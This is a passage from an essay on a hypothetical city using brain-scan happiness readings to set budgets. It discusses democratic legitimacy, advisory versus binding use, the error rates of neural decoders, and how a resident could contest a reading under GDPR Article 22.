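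Defenders of measurement reply that no budget is neutral. Cost-benefit analysis and WELLBYs each rest on a view of what matters, and a council that uses no formula still puts a value on a quiet bedroom when it refuses to pay for one. Every government weighs people's lives by some measure, they argue, so it may as well state that measure openly.

They are right that the city cannot avoid taking some position, but some measures leave more of the judgment to residents than others. When a woman who fasts rates her life from 0 to 10, she can apply her own standard and give a hard month a 9. When she says what she would pay for something, she also decides what matters to her, although a richer neighbour's answer carries more weight. A reading of hedonic tone doesn't let her apply her own standard or decide what matters to her.

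Residents could also vote to adopt the measure. A council that had campaigned on maximising hedonic tone and won would have far more authority to do it than officials who had quietly installed the software. Majorities settle other contested questions this way, within the limits set by basic rights. But the next majority must be able to reverse the decision, and after ten years the city might have no staff left who could draw up a budget without the system.

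A middle position is to use the readings as evidence without making them binding. The council would receive them along with costs, health data and survey answers, then vote and give its reasons. Frey and Stutzer similarly wanted happiness research to inform democratic debate. The council would also vote on choices that no scan can settle, such as how much priority to give the worse off.

An advisory number risks becoming binding by habit. If the bus scores 6,000 points and the barriers score 5,000, a councillor can justify voting for the bus by pointing to the total, but has to explain a vote for the barriers. Officials could reduce this pressure by publishing the totals under several calibration functions and several degrees of priority, especially when these choices change which option wins.

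### Contesting a reading

Disputes would be sharpest where a decision about one person depended on a reading. Suppose the city gives its last place in sleep therapy to whoever has the lower reading. Petra's is 6 and another resident's is 5, so the other resident gets the place, even though Petra says she has not felt so bad in years.

She may well be right. If readings and real feelings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that the readings put two randomly chosen people in the wrong order is

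$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The pain decoder achieved a correlation of 0.74 for heat in a laboratory, which means the chance of error is about 23 percent. The model of pleasure and pain over time achieved 0.10, which means the chance is 47 percent, little better than tossing a coin. Neither experiment compared different people's everyday moods, where decoders might do worse.

Petra could ask for a second scan, since coffee or head movement may have distorted the first. To challenge the result further, she would need her recording, the decoder, and evidence of how well it works on people like her. If she argued that the decoder was biased, her main evidence would be her own account of how she felt, which the scan was supposed to improve on. She also could not show that her points were worth less than the other resident's. She would lose nearly every appeal if she had to prove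 the city wrong, so the city, which chose the instrument, should have to prove that the reading is reliable.

European law would give some help to a person who objected to a city's decision based on her brain readings. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can contest certain automated decisions about them and ask for human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that even calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The city therefore could not avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the reading implied. Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics, told UN News (2025) that people should be able to get redress without understanding the technology. In the United States, most of the 2026 bills on neural data rely on state attorneys general for enforcement, though some would let individuals sue (Cooley, 2026).

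A human reviewer would still need a rule for cases where Petra's own account differs from her reading. One sensible rule would let the reviewer use a low reading to get her help she did not ask for, but not use a high reading to overrule her when she says she is suffering. Some people would exaggerate, as some already do with their doctors, and the city would have to accept that its decisions again depended partly on how people answered questions.

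The bus route would be harder to contest than the therapy. It is not a decision about any one person, so Article 22 would not apply. With a sample of 1,900 people from 12,000, each reading represents about six residents, most of whom have not been scanned, so a woman who thinks the system has misjudged her street may have no reading to challenge. She can challenge the method in court, or vote for councillors who promise to ignore the total, provided the council still has the power to ignore it.
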